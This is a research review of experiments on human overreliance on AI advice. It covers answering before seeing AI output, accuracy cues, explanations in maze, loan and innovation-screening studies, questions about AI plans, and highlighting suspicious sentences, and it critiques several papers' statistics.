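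People who answer first sometimes change their answers readily. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images and then saw the output of an accurate AI. When it disagreed with them, they accepted its diagnosis 79% of the time. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 of their errors and changed 46 correct answers to wrong ones. If the AI had been failing, the same readiness to accept its diagnoses would have led them to abandon many correct answers.

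### A case where answering first did protect people

The clearest recent evidence in favour of answering first comes from education. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers in China to answer before seeing AI advice, to see the advice first or to work without AI. In each of 12 classroom scenarios, they picked one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. Half of the advice matched an expert panel's answer, and the other half contained a plausible mistake. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work, and the misleading advice treated the pupil's silence as a lack of engagement.

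When the advice was misleading, trainees who answered first chose the right plan and reason 54% of the time, compared with 37% for those who saw the advice first. Those who answered first did about as well as the group without AI. When the advice was good, the two groups scored 65% and 66%, although the study was too small to rule out a moderate drop in accuracy from answering first.

| | Advice | AI first | Answer first |
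|---|---|---|---|
| Schlicker and colleagues, last block | Always wrong | 65% | 52% |
| Yan, misleading advice | Wrong | 37% | 54% |
| Yan, good advice | Right | 66% | 65% |
| Everett and colleagues, overall score | Mostly right | 85% | 82% |

The results probably differ partly because the classroom scenarios, like the meal photos, contained the evidence against the bad advice. A trainee could reread the text and find the notes and the finished work. A faint murmur is harder to point to, and a physician who isn't sure they heard one has little reason to overrule a system that is supposedly right 96% of the time. Yan's trainees also got bad advice from the start, before the AI could gain a reputation for being reliable.

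How people learn of the disagreement may also matter. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested a design that showed the AI's advice only when it contradicted the person's own answer. Participants followed the advice less than usual. They kept 84% of their correct answers when the advice was wrong, but also 41% of their wrong answers when it was right, and overall accuracy did not change significantly.

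Answering first reassures patients, whether or not it improves accuracy. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's dislike of diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician assessed the case independently before looking at the AI's output. They saw this order as a safeguard against wrong advice, but the heart-sound study gives some reason to doubt that it is one.

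### Accuracy cues for each case

Another approach is to tell reviewers which outputs to distrust. A research group in Lahore tested this after measuring how much bad advice impaired physicians' diagnoses. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial from mid-2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered evaluating its output critically. For half of them, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the six cases. This group scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for those whose advice had no inserted errors, an adjusted difference of 14 points. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

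In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tried to reduce the damage. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three of the cases. A randomly chosen half also saw two accuracy cues: ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard medical tests, and a rating of its advice on each case, shown as a number and a traffic light.

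According to the trial's entry on the registry site ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three AI models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) gave each piece of advice a confidence rating, and the software set the light's color from the average. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain is about half the 14-point drop that planted errors caused in the earlier trial, though the two trials used different AI models and physicians. Physicians could have ignored the cues, so using them was not a required step.

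The same physicians saw both cues, so the result does not show which one worked. The overall score also does not show how much of the gain came from the three flawed cases. The lights may also have worked by giving physicians new information, since a red light is in effect a second opinion from three AI models. A physician could discard advice marked with a red light without looking any harder at the case.

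The planted errors may have made the cues look better than they would be in practice. An AI model can probably detect a mistake that a researcher has inserted into otherwise good advice, but is less likely to detect one that it would make itself. In this study, GPT-5.1 both supplied the advice and helped to rate it.

### Where to look, or work on every case

No trial described here compared accuracy cues directly with answering first. Answering first takes more effort on every case than using a cue, and it leaves reviewers to decide whether to trust their own answer or the AI's. A cue can help with that decision, but how much it helps depends on the accuracy of the method that generates it.

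The invented reviewer from the start of the report caught two of the ten errors in 100 outputs without a required step and five with one. Suppose that software instead flags 20 outputs as doubtful, and that the reviewer catches 60% of the errors in those but only 10% of the errors in the rest, which they no longer check carefully. If the flagged outputs contain seven of the ten errors, the reviewer catches between four and five, almost as many as with the required step, while checking only a fifth of the outputs carefully. If they contain two, as they would on average with random flagging, the reviewer catches two, the same number as with neither flags nor a required step.

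Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, observed this shift of attention. They asked 120 online workers to correct the boxes that an AI had drawn around cars and other objects in street scenes. Half of the workers saw each box coloured on a scale from blue, for low uncertainty about its position, to red, for high uncertainty. These workers corrected more of the uncertain boxes and fewer of the others than workers who saw no colours. They also finished each image about 7% faster, and their boxes matched the true outlines slightly better (89.0% overlap against 88.3%). The gain was clearest on the harder images.

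Reviewers can still make the wrong decision when they know which cases to check. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined questions on which the AI had low confidence, which a system would pass on to a human. People who saw the AI's suggestions adopted 77% of the correct ones and 61% of the wrong ones. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of fact-checking, people saw only the evidence the AI had found on such cases, without its verdict. This raised their accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI's verdict was right and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. The method combines both approaches, using the AI's confidence to select the cases and requiring people to reach their own conclusions on them.

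Cues such as citations can also mislead people who answer first and then check the sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions on their own, then read an AI's answer and rated whether each passage it cited supported that answer before making a final decision. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. But in 48 decisions, the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. Physicians gave up their correct answer in 2 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the AI, and in 15 of the 23 where they thought at least one did, although no citation could really have supported the wrong answer. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations at random, so some wrong answers may simply have been more convincing than others.

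Schlicker and colleagues recommend that AI systems show how uncertain they are, but a failure like the one in the heart-sound study could make a system's confidence estimates wrong as well as its answers. A classifier that misses every murmur might report high confidence each time. An uncertainty cue from a separate system would be safer, provided that the two systems do not fail for the same reason.

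For the same reason, some checking of unflagged cases seems necessary. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues warn that their workers' neglect of the blue boxes was sensible only while the AI's estimates were accurate. They suggest regularly asking reviewers to inspect some high-confidence outputs and tracking how many need correcting, to detect drift in the estimates.

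## Reading the machine's reasons: mazes, loan decisions and innovation proposals

An accuracy cue shows reviewers which outputs to check, but not what might be wrong with them. Designers often add an explanation, hoping reviewers will notice when the AI's reasons are bad. Explanations are the usual alternative to making reviewers do the work themselves, but reviewers can skip them unless the software requires reading them. Explanations have a poor record of helping people catch errors. In the meal-planning experiment, for instance, people with explanations caught far fewer of the AI's errors than people using the forcing designs.

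*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* proposes that this record reflects the effort of checking an AI's answer. Accepting the answer takes almost no effort, so people check only when it seems worthwhile. The researchers argue that in most earlier experiments, checking the explanation was about as much work as doing the task. A 2023 article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, gives the example of a reading test. Participants could check the AI by reading the passage themselves or by working through its explanation. Neither was easier, so many just accepted the answer.

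If this is right, explanations should reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check. The researchers tested this prediction with mazes.

### Five maze studies

Each maze had a starting point and four exits, only one of which was correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot tests. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed the route carefully could see the mistake. The participants, all online workers, first practised with feedback on their answers. In the main part of each study they got no feedback, and nobody told them how accurate the AI was.

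The basic explanation was a route highlighted on the maze. The researchers also tried written directions ("left, left, up"), a highlighted route that stopped where it hit a wall, and one that turned blue after passing through a wall.

| Study | New participants | What varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Size of maze, highlighted route or none | Highlighting reduced overreliance in the largest mazes |
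| 2 | 170 | Written directions or highlighted route | Overreliance was higher with written directions |
| 3 | 31 | How obvious the explanation made an error | Nobody accepted a wrong exit when the route changed colour |
| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | The larger bonus reduced overreliance |
| 5 | 76 | Pay that people would give up for an explanation | People gave up more in harder mazes and for clearer explanations |

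The second and third studies compared their new participants with groups from the earlier ones, so the total is 731 people.

In the first study, the mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. People who saw only the AI's suggestion accepted more wrong exits in the medium mazes than in the small ones. Highlighting the route made no clear difference at either size, but it reduced overreliance and raised overall accuracy in the largest mazes. This gain matters because the forcing designs in the meal experiment did not raise accuracy. However, the maze researchers had not planned the accuracy analysis in advance.

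The researchers had predicted that highlighting would make no difference in small mazes, and they took the result as confirmation. But the range of plausible effects in small mazes included the effect they found in the largest mazes. The study provides good evidence that highlighting helps in hard mazes, but much weaker evidence that it does nothing in easy ones.

Written directions contained the same information as the highlighted route, but participants had to trace each step on the maze themselves. They accepted about as many wrong exits with the directions as with no explanation. This is perhaps the most useful result for designers, because many AI systems present explanations as paragraphs that the reader has to check against the evidence line by line.

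The zero in the third study comes from only 15 people, each of whom saw about three wrong suggestions. The study also uses "explanation" loosely. The route turned blue only when the AI was wrong, so the colour alerted participants to errors without their having to follow the AI's reasoning. Software that could detect illegal routes so reliably could withhold those suggestions instead.

The fifth study used a method from psychology for putting a price on mental effort. Participants chose repeatedly between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an added explanation for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower payment after each choice until the two options seemed equally attractive. On average, people gave up 19 more credits for a highlighted route than for written directions, and 17 more for a highlighted route in a medium maze than in a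 small one. The sums were tiny, since 100 credits in a medium maze were worth 10 cents, but people most valued the kind of explanation that had also reduced overreliance the most.

### When checking is worth the effort

The paper gives its cost-benefit account in words, but a simple inequality captures most of it. A person checks the AI's answer when

*p* × *d* × *V* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *d* is the chance that checking reveals the error, *V* is the value of catching it and *c* is the cost of the effort.

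Suppose the bonus is 50 cents, as in the fourth study, and the AI is wrong 20% of the time. Suppose also that participants value their time at the studies' basic rate of $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. Following a highlighted route takes 15 seconds, following written directions takes 45 seconds, and either method reveals 90% of the AI's errors (these three figures are invented). Assume that a person who catches an error finds the right exit in no extra time.

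| Situation | Expected gain from checking | Cost of checking | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted route, 50-cent bonus | 9 cents | 5 cents | Yes |
| Written directions, 50-cent bonus | 9 cents | 15 cents | No |
| Highlighted route, 1-cent bonus | 0.2 cents | 5 cents | No |
| Highlighted route, 50-cent bonus, AI wrong 10% of the time | 4.5 cents | 5 cents | No |

The first three rows match the direction of the results in the second and fourth studies. Real participants were less calculating than this. Most of the studies paid no bonus, but some people still checked, presumably because they wanted to get the answer right or enjoyed the mazes.

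The result in the last row is a problem for anyone who relies on people to review an accurate AI system. With these numbers, checking stops being worthwhile once the AI is right about 89% of the time. So reviewers have the least reason to check the most accurate systems, and they will miss most of the few errors those systems make.

A reviewer's decision to check an AI's output also depends on how often they believe the AI is wrong, which may be far from its actual error rate. The physicians in the heart-sound study had heard that the classifier was 96% accurate. Someone who believes that expects each check to be a fifth as likely to find an error as someone who believes the AI is right 80% of the time. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people put in less effort when an AI was confident. This saves time if the AI's confidence is accurate, but it also means that people check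 its confident errors least carefully.

The inequality also helps to explain why an organisation might want a required step. Reviewers weigh the effort of checking against what catching an error is worth to them, which may be much less than it is worth to a patient or a customer. Suppose the error in the last row of the table would cost someone else $50. Checking then has an expected benefit of $4.50 and takes effort worth 5 cents, but a reviewer who thinks only of the 50-cent bonus will still skip it. The organisation can raise the reviewer's reward, make checking easier or require the effort.

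The maze researchers suggest that forcing functions work by making reliance on the AI take more effort. A person who has to answer first has already done the work, so they save little effort by ignoring what they found. But answering first doesn't raise *d*, the chance that the effort reveals an error. The physicians who answered first in the heart-sound study had this problem whenever the classifier disagreed with them. A good explanation can help by pointing the reviewer to something they can check.

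The inequality leaves out the harm that checking can do when the AI is right. If checking led people to reject a correct exit 5% of the time, the expected gain in the first row of the table would fall from 9 cents to 7. For an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, the gain would fall from 4.5 cents to about 2. The maze studies focused on wrong suggestions and mostly did not report how often people rejected right ones, but the higher accuracy in the largest mazes suggests that highlighting did not cause many such mistakes.

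### Explanations that people cannot check as easily

Mazes suit the theory especially well because a route either crosses a wall or doesn't, and the researchers made sure that every wrong route did. They had first tested similar predictions with questions about Wikipedia passages, in which the explanation highlighted the AI's answer in the text. They preregistered two such studies but stopped both early, with far fewer participants than planned, because the effects did not seem large. They thought even the longer passages were too easy to skim, and they also revised their hypotheses before moving to mazes. They may well be right about the passages, but the theory's support so far comes from a task they chose to fit it.

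They acknowledge that real AI systems rarely give such perfect explanations. An image classifier, for example, may highlight the part of a picture that most influenced its answer, but a reviewer can't tell from the highlighting whether that part supports the answer.

Some designers have tried to combine explanations with forcing by leaving part of the explanation for the reader to complete. In the experiments on partial solutions mentioned earlier (264 and 210 participants), this reduced overreliance less than showing the complete solution did. The inequality suggests that this is because leaving a gap adds effort without making errors easier to see, whereas a complete solution gives the reader more steps to check.

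Explanations also helped radiologists in an experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They worked without AI, or with an AI diagnosis in one of three formats: the diagnosis alone, a comparison of several possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step account of the reasoning. They were most accurate with the step-by-step account, possibly because each step refers to a finding they can look for in the image, much as a maze-solver can look for a wall. However, overall accuracy can also rise because people follow good advice more readily, so this result does not by itself show that the radiologists caught more of the AI's errors.

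The radiologists did less well with a list of possible diagnoses than with a single line of reasoning, although a list might seem the best way to keep a physician's mind open. A list gives the reader more to check without showing which item deserves attention.

Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a less encouraging result from another medical study, published in Nature Medicine, in which primary care physicians and members of the public looked at images of skin. According to the article, adding explanations to an AI's recommendation may do more harm than good in some situations, because users may find them too persuasive.

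### Screening innovation proposals

A bad explanation in a maze task contains a visible mistake, but an explanation of whether an idea is promising can be persuasive and wrong without one.

In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to such explanations. They worked with MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose, on 48 real applications to its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. Screeners used a standard list of criteria to decide whether each application was good enough for the next round. Some criteria were objective, meaning the facts could settle them, and others depended on the screener's opinion.

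GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each application. The experiment had three conditions: no AI, the recommendation alone, and the recommendation with a written explanation. Each screener worked under two randomly chosen conditions and reviewed a random selection of applications.

Of the 228 participants, 72 were experts, here meaning employees, sponsors or reviewers of MIT Solve, and 156 were screeners from the wider community, though news reports describe the whole group as experienced evaluators. They made 3,002 decisions, about 13 per participant and 63 per application, according to Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*.

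With either form of AI help, screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an application than they were without it. The explanation made no difference when GPT-4 recommended passing an application, or failing it on objective criteria. When GPT-4 recommended failing an application on subjective criteria, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if they could read an explanation. Experts and community screeners responded similarly.

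Explanations had more influence where there was less to verify, which is close to the opposite of what an organisation would want. A screener can check an explanation that an application lacks a required document, but has little to check in an explanation that an idea is not original enough. In terms of the inequality, the explanations did not raise the chance of finding an error, but they may have made people think an error was less likely.

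Lane and colleagues also recorded mouse movements. When GPT-4 recommended failing an application on objective criteria, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had an explanation. The researchers see this as a sign of closer scrutiny. But nobody assigned screeners to click more or less, so those who already disagreed with the recommendation may have clicked around for material to support their view.

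Following the AI more often is good only if the AI is right. A later version of the paper compares the screeners' decisions with those of an independent expert panel. Wright (2026) quotes its main findings in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, an article for the technology magazine iStart. Recommendations improved the quality of decisions when given alone but not when given with explanations, although people followed the explained ones more. The explanations made screeners especially likely to accept a recommendation to reject an application, including when the panel would have advanced it. The researchers attribute this to a loss of "productive overrides", in which a person checks a wrong recommendation and correctly departs from it.

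A summary by the technology company Okoone, *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, adds that screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's 54% of the time without AI help and roughly 75% with either kind of help. If those figures are right, adding an explanation changed which recommendations screeners agreed with but hardly changed how often they agreed. An organisation that monitored only the rate of agreement would have missed the difference.

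The evidence that the AI improved screening decisions is less consistent than the evidence that its explanations influenced them. *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, an account of the same experiment from the Foster School of Business at Boussioux's university, reports that AI assistance improved screening with or without explanations. The later paper reports an improvement only from recommendations without explanations. All versions report that explanations made people follow the AI more, and none reports that explanations led to better decisions than recommendations alone.

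The measure of quality is also limited, because a decision counted as correct if it matched the panel's, and on subjective criteria the panel could be wrong. Nobody knows which of the rejected projects would have improved anyone's health. Agreement with a few experts is a reasonable standard for a first screening, but the experiment can show only that explanations moved screeners away from those experts' judgement, not that they made the decisions less accurate.

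How much the extra rejections matter depends on the stage of the decision. At a first screening, later reviewers can still reject a weak application that gets through, but they never see a strong one that was turned down. An explanation that makes people readier to reject is therefore most harmful early on. It might help in fraud detection, where wrongly clearing a case can be worse than investigating an innocent one. Okoone reports that the researchers make a similar distinction and propose testing systems that give reasons both for and against each application. Such a system would let the screener compare two arguments, but the radiologists' results with lists of diagnoses are a reason to test whether it helps.

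### Reviewers with money at stake

If people skip checks because the reward is too small, paying them for accuracy should help. The 50-cent bonus in the maze studies reduced overreliance, and a much larger set of experiments found a similar effect. In *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave 3,132 people difficult questions that they could decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the AI almost never declined. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident.

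When the researchers rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, participants asked for the AI's advice less, followed it less and answered more accurately. They also declined to answer more often, but still far less than people who had no AI, so the incentives only partly offset the effect of having it. Because the advice was always wrong, the experiments cannot show whether the same incentives would also make people reject good advice.

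Payment can have a different effect when an explanation contains something the reviewer would prefer not to know. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, studied people who decided on loans with the help of an AI that predicted the risk of default. In the experiment, registered in 2025 as *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, participants chose whether a private lender should approve two real $10,000 loans or only one. Before deciding, they could choose whether to see the AI's prediction and whether to see an explanation of it.

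Some participants received a fixed bonus. The others received a bonus only if the loan was repaid, so their interests matched the lender's. According to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the paper, the fixed bonus was 50 cents and the repayment bonus was $1. People offered the repayment bonus were more likely to look at the prediction but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. The summary also gives this increase as 19.5%, which implies that avoidance rose from about 45% to about 54%.

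The explanations could reveal that the AI was rating borrowers lower for being non-White or female. Participants who learned this were more likely to override the AI's recommendation, even though following it would have maximised profit. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment could therefore avoid having to choose between money and fairness by not reading the explanation.

Chan describes this as wilful ignorance. The effect faded when the explanation was presented as purely financial or when the borrowers' demographic details were hidden. If people had avoided explanations only because the prediction was all they needed to make money, they would have avoided all explanations equally.

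In this experiment, unlike in the maze studies, the AI's recommendation was not a mistake from the lender's point of view, so a higher reward for profitable decisions gave people no reason to look for a problem. The *V* in the inequality is the value of catching an error to the person doing the checking, and a bank that wants to prevent discrimination may be paying its staff for something else. Such a bank could not assume that employees would discover that a model was biased just because they could press a button to see its reasons. It could display the reasons automatically, but employees could still ignore them.

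Chan's second experiment, registered as *Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025), suggests that people also undervalue explanations for a reason unrelated to fairness. Participants predicted whether a loan applicant had repaid, and could buy an explanation of the AI's prediction. Each participant stated the most they would pay, and bought the explanation if a randomly drawn price was no higher than that, so they gained nothing by misstating their limit. Some participants had private information about the applicant that the explanation could help them use.

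Suppose a loan officer knows that an applicant has just lost their job, but the AI predicts that the applicant will repay. If the explanation shows that the prediction rests mainly on the applicant's salary, the officer should probably overrule it. If the prediction rests on large savings, the officer can accept it. The explanation is valuable because the officer would act differently in the two cases, but to recognise this, they have to think through both before reading it.

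Participants tended not to reason this way, and they offered too little for explanations that would have made their predictions more accurate. This qualifies the maze researchers' view that overreliance is a strategic choice. People in the maze studies did place a higher value on the explanations that helped most, so they seem to respond to effort and benefit in the right direction. But a person who underestimates what an explanation could reveal will skip some checks that they would themselves have considered worth the effort.

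## Answering questions about an AI's plan before accepting its draft

Reviewers can easily skip an explanation, so some designers make them answer questions about the AI's approach instead. Ghosh and colleagues tested such questions on AI plans in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Many AI tools now write a plan listing their steps before they start a task, and a reviewer may be able to catch a misunderstanding there without checking every sentence of the draft.

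### Five tasks, three planted errors

In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 214 people in the UK and US through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. In an hour-long session, each person reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written in advance for five tasks. For three tasks, the researchers had told GPT-4o to put an error in the plan, and the draft followed the faulty plan.

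| Task | Length of source and draft (words) | Planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Library notice (warm-up) | 22 and 45 | None |
| Report on reviews of a productivity app | 971 and 521 | One step said to emphasise the positives |
| Essay in favour of importing medicines | 944 and 651 | None |
| Summary of a council meeting for the mayor | 592 and 510 | No step covered follow-up actions, which the task asked for |
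| Summary of a news article for the Anne Frank House | 465 and 118 | Two steps added themes that this audience did not need |

In the app task, many reviewers complained about vanishing reminders and unreliable syncing, but the AI's draft described a largely positive experience, with minor problems in a few reviews.

Participants read the plan and draft and rated how ready both were to use. The 60 people in the no-questions group then just clicked "Proceed". The 45 in the assumptions group picked at least one step of the plan and identified what the AI had assumed in proposing it, choosing from two suggested answers or writing their own. The 50 in the what-if group picked the most critical step and described in a few words what would happen if it failed or changed. The remaining 59 answered both sets of questions.

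Everyone then rated readiness again and wrote feedback on what needed fixing, which could earn them a bonus if it was good. The researchers counted feedback as accurate if it identified the planted error, or reported no error where they had planted none. The no-questions group also had to write feedback, so the experiment may understate how much the questions would add when people would otherwise just click once.

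### Better than what-if questions, but perhaps not better than none

The assumptions group missed the fewest planted errors and the what-if group missed the most, a significant difference (p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons). The paper shows the rates only in a chart, but the test statistic implies a gap of roughly 15 to 19 percentage points if people missed between a fifth and four-fifths of the errors overall. The assumptions group was also the most accurate across all five tasks, but again only its lead over the what-if group was significant.

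In these direct comparisons, no group that answered questions differed significantly from the no-questions group in accuracy, overreliance or underreliance. The paper's main claim is that the assumptions questions "most effectively reduced overreliance". The direct comparisons support this only relative to the other types of question. They do not show that asking the assumptions questions is better than asking none, which an organisation would want to know before adding them.

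There is slightly more evidence that the questions changed people's minds. The assumptions group revised its readiness ratings significantly more often than the no-questions group, but the result was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for individual differences and repeated answers.

The comparison between the two kinds of question also provides weaker evidence than the test result suggests. The size of the reported effect implies that the test treated about 285 answers as separate, although they came from only 95 people. Someone who reads one draft carefully will probably read the next one carefully too, so answers from the same person are probably related.

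Dropout may also have affected the results. The researchers assigned people to the groups in turn, so the groups should have been nearly equal in size. They attribute the differences in final size to people leaving early. If so, at least a quarter of the assumptions group dropped out. If the least motivated people left, those who remained would look more careful even if the questions had no effect.

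### An adjusted model with the ranking reversed

Appendix C of the paper analyses accuracy with a statistical model that accounts for repeated answers from the same person and for differences between people, such as their familiarity with AI. This model should give a better comparison, but it ranks the groups in the opposite order. The odds ratio for the assumptions group is 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.75). Taken literally, the group's odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the no-questions group.

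| Group | Rank on raw accuracy | Accuracy in the model, as printed | Accuracy if the model predicted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1 | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 2 | 42% | 58% |
| No questions | 3 | 52% | 48% |
| What-if | 4 | 58% | 42% |

The researchers most likely coded the outcome backwards, so that the model predicted the chance of being wrong. That would explain why people were less accurate on the tasks with planted errors in the raw data but appear more accurate on them in the model. Everyone did all five tasks, so adjusting for differences between people could not have made the hardest tasks look the easiest.

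The appendix's wording supports the same reading. It interprets the result to mean that the assumptions questions made people less likely to judge the drafts incorrectly, and says this is consistent with the raw results. The main text, however, interprets the odds ratio as printed and describes the assumptions group as less accurate.

If the coding is reversed, the odds ratio for accuracy becomes 1 ÷ 0.45, or about 2.2, in favour of the assumptions questions. That would resolve the contradiction in direction, but it wouldn't settle whether these questions were better than asking no questions. For that comparison, the paper gives p = 0.002 in one place and p = 0.33 in another. The second figure includes a correction for multiple comparisons, but a rough calculation suggests that the correction should have raised 0.002 only to about 0.01.

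Another of the corrected p-values looks wrong. The paper reports p = 0.06 for the 9-point gap between the assumptions group and the group that answered both sets, which is lower than the p-value it reports for the 19-point gap between the assumptions and no-questions groups. The p-values may have been matched to the wrong pairs of groups, so the experiment may have found a real benefit over no questions. Confirming this would require the original data or a correction from the researchers.

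### Clues in the suggested answers

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that reviewers of plans do better when they analyse an argument than when they test a hypothesis. But the two kinds of question also gave reviewers different amounts of information. The what-if questions used the same template for every task, whereas GPT-4o wrote separate assumptions questions for each step of each plan, and some of its suggested answers hinted at the planted error.

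One suggested answer for the faulty step in the app task was that a balanced view of positives and negatives would be more persuasive. One for the last step in the council task was that action items are not the focus of executive awareness, and action items were what the plan had left out. Participants had to open the questions for only one step, so not everyone saw these hints, but nobody in the what-if group could see them. A version in which people wrote their own answers would show how much the hints mattered.

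The researchers also interviewed 12 other people while they worked. Both kinds of question led people to go back to parts of the plan and the source text they had skipped. One participant had skimmed the app report without knowing where to start checking. The assumptions questions led them to a specific step, where they noticed that the AI seemed to assume it had information nobody had given it. Questions could plausibly help in this way even without hints.

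The choice of errors makes the scores harder to interpret. The council transcript records a vote to close an alley so that a software company can expand. It sets no obvious follow-up action, so anyone who checked it for actions missing from the draft would have found little. The draft also stated that the vote was unanimous, which the transcript does not establish. The researchers scored feedback against their own list of errors, so someone who objected to the claim of unanimity but not to the missing actions would apparently have counted as overreliant.

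### Questions that feel helpful

Participants rated answering both sets of questions as significantly more helpful than answering either set alone, but the group that answered both did not miss significantly fewer errors than any other group. Participants also found answering both sets more mentally demanding than answering the assumptions questions alone, and they may have taken the extra effort as a sign that the questions were helping.

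The abstract describes a different mismatch, in which people found the what-if questions more helpful although the assumptions questions worked better. The evidence for this is weak, because helpfulness ratings for the two sets did not differ significantly, and six of the 12 interviewees liked the assumptions questions most, while four preferred the what-if questions.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made in carrying it out. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully. Participants could read the assumptions without having to identify any themselves, so the study did not test a required step.

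### Why long drafts are hard to review

In the meal-planning experiment, participants had one suggestion to compare with one photo. A 500-word draft contains many claims, and a reviewer doesn't know which need checking. Suppose a draft makes 30 factual claims and each has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. At half a minute per claim, checking them all would take 15 minutes, which may be longer than the reviewer would have taken to write a rough version.

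Even then, the reviewer could miss the problem, because every quotation in a report can be genuine while the selection misrepresents the reviews, as in the app task. Ghosh and colleagues point out that reviewers of plans and drafts have to judge whether the AI took the right approach as well as whether its output is correct. There may also be no single right answer to compare the draft with. Welzel and Vincent (2026) note in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* that most earlier research on overreliance used multiple-choice decisions with clear right and wrong answers.

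AI reviewers, too, have trouble catching omissions, which leave no wrong sentence to notice. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review the papers. Together the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were pieces of information Litvak had deleted.

Expertise does not reliably stop people from accepting AI errors. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) describes a newsroom where staff used AI to help turn articles into short videos. An editor found 15 major errors in the videos. Eleven came from the AI, and the staff had accepted and filmed them.

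### Highlighting possible errors

Reviewers of long texts often don't know where to look, so software can mark suspicious passages for them. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* with 12 people who read AI answers about the internal documents of fictional companies. Some answers contained a planted claim that contradicted the documents, one that the documents didn't support, or both. Participants had five minutes per answer to complete a three-question quiz on the facts and could open the documents at any time.

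Each person reviewed 20 answers with each of four displays. They got 78% of the quiz questions right without highlights, 84% when the software highlighted suspicious sentences in one colour, 88% when separate colours distinguished contradictions from unsupported claims, and 87% when each highlight also had a written explanation. All three highlighted displays were significantly better than no highlights, but neither the separate colours nor the explanations made a significant further difference.

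Participants ranked the displays with more information as more useful, and ranked the one with explanations highest. They opened the documents about nine times per 20 answers with explanations and 12 times with only the two colours. That difference could be due to chance, but some participants said the explanations let them answer immediately or served as extracts from the documents. Explanations may therefore feel useful partly because they let people skip checking the source.

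The highlights were unusually good. GPT-5, which also wrote the answers, flagged all 104 sentences with planted errors and only 19 of the 501 sound ones. In a further test, the researchers reversed the labels on ten of 20 new answers. Participants got 79% of the quiz questions right on those ten and 90% on the others. The two sets used different questions, so this is only preliminary evidence that bad highlights do harm.

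In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) got a less encouraging result with highlights based on the AI's own uncertainty. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, along with AI answers that were wrong half the time. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw each word shaded according to the AI's uncertainty when generating it. A second saw an uncertainty score for each step of the AI's reasoning, a third saw one score for the whole answer, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

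| | No uncertainty shown | Words shaded |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI overall | 67% | 73% |
| Agreed when the AI was right | 83% | 89% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 52% | 57% |
| Final answer correct | 66% | 65% |

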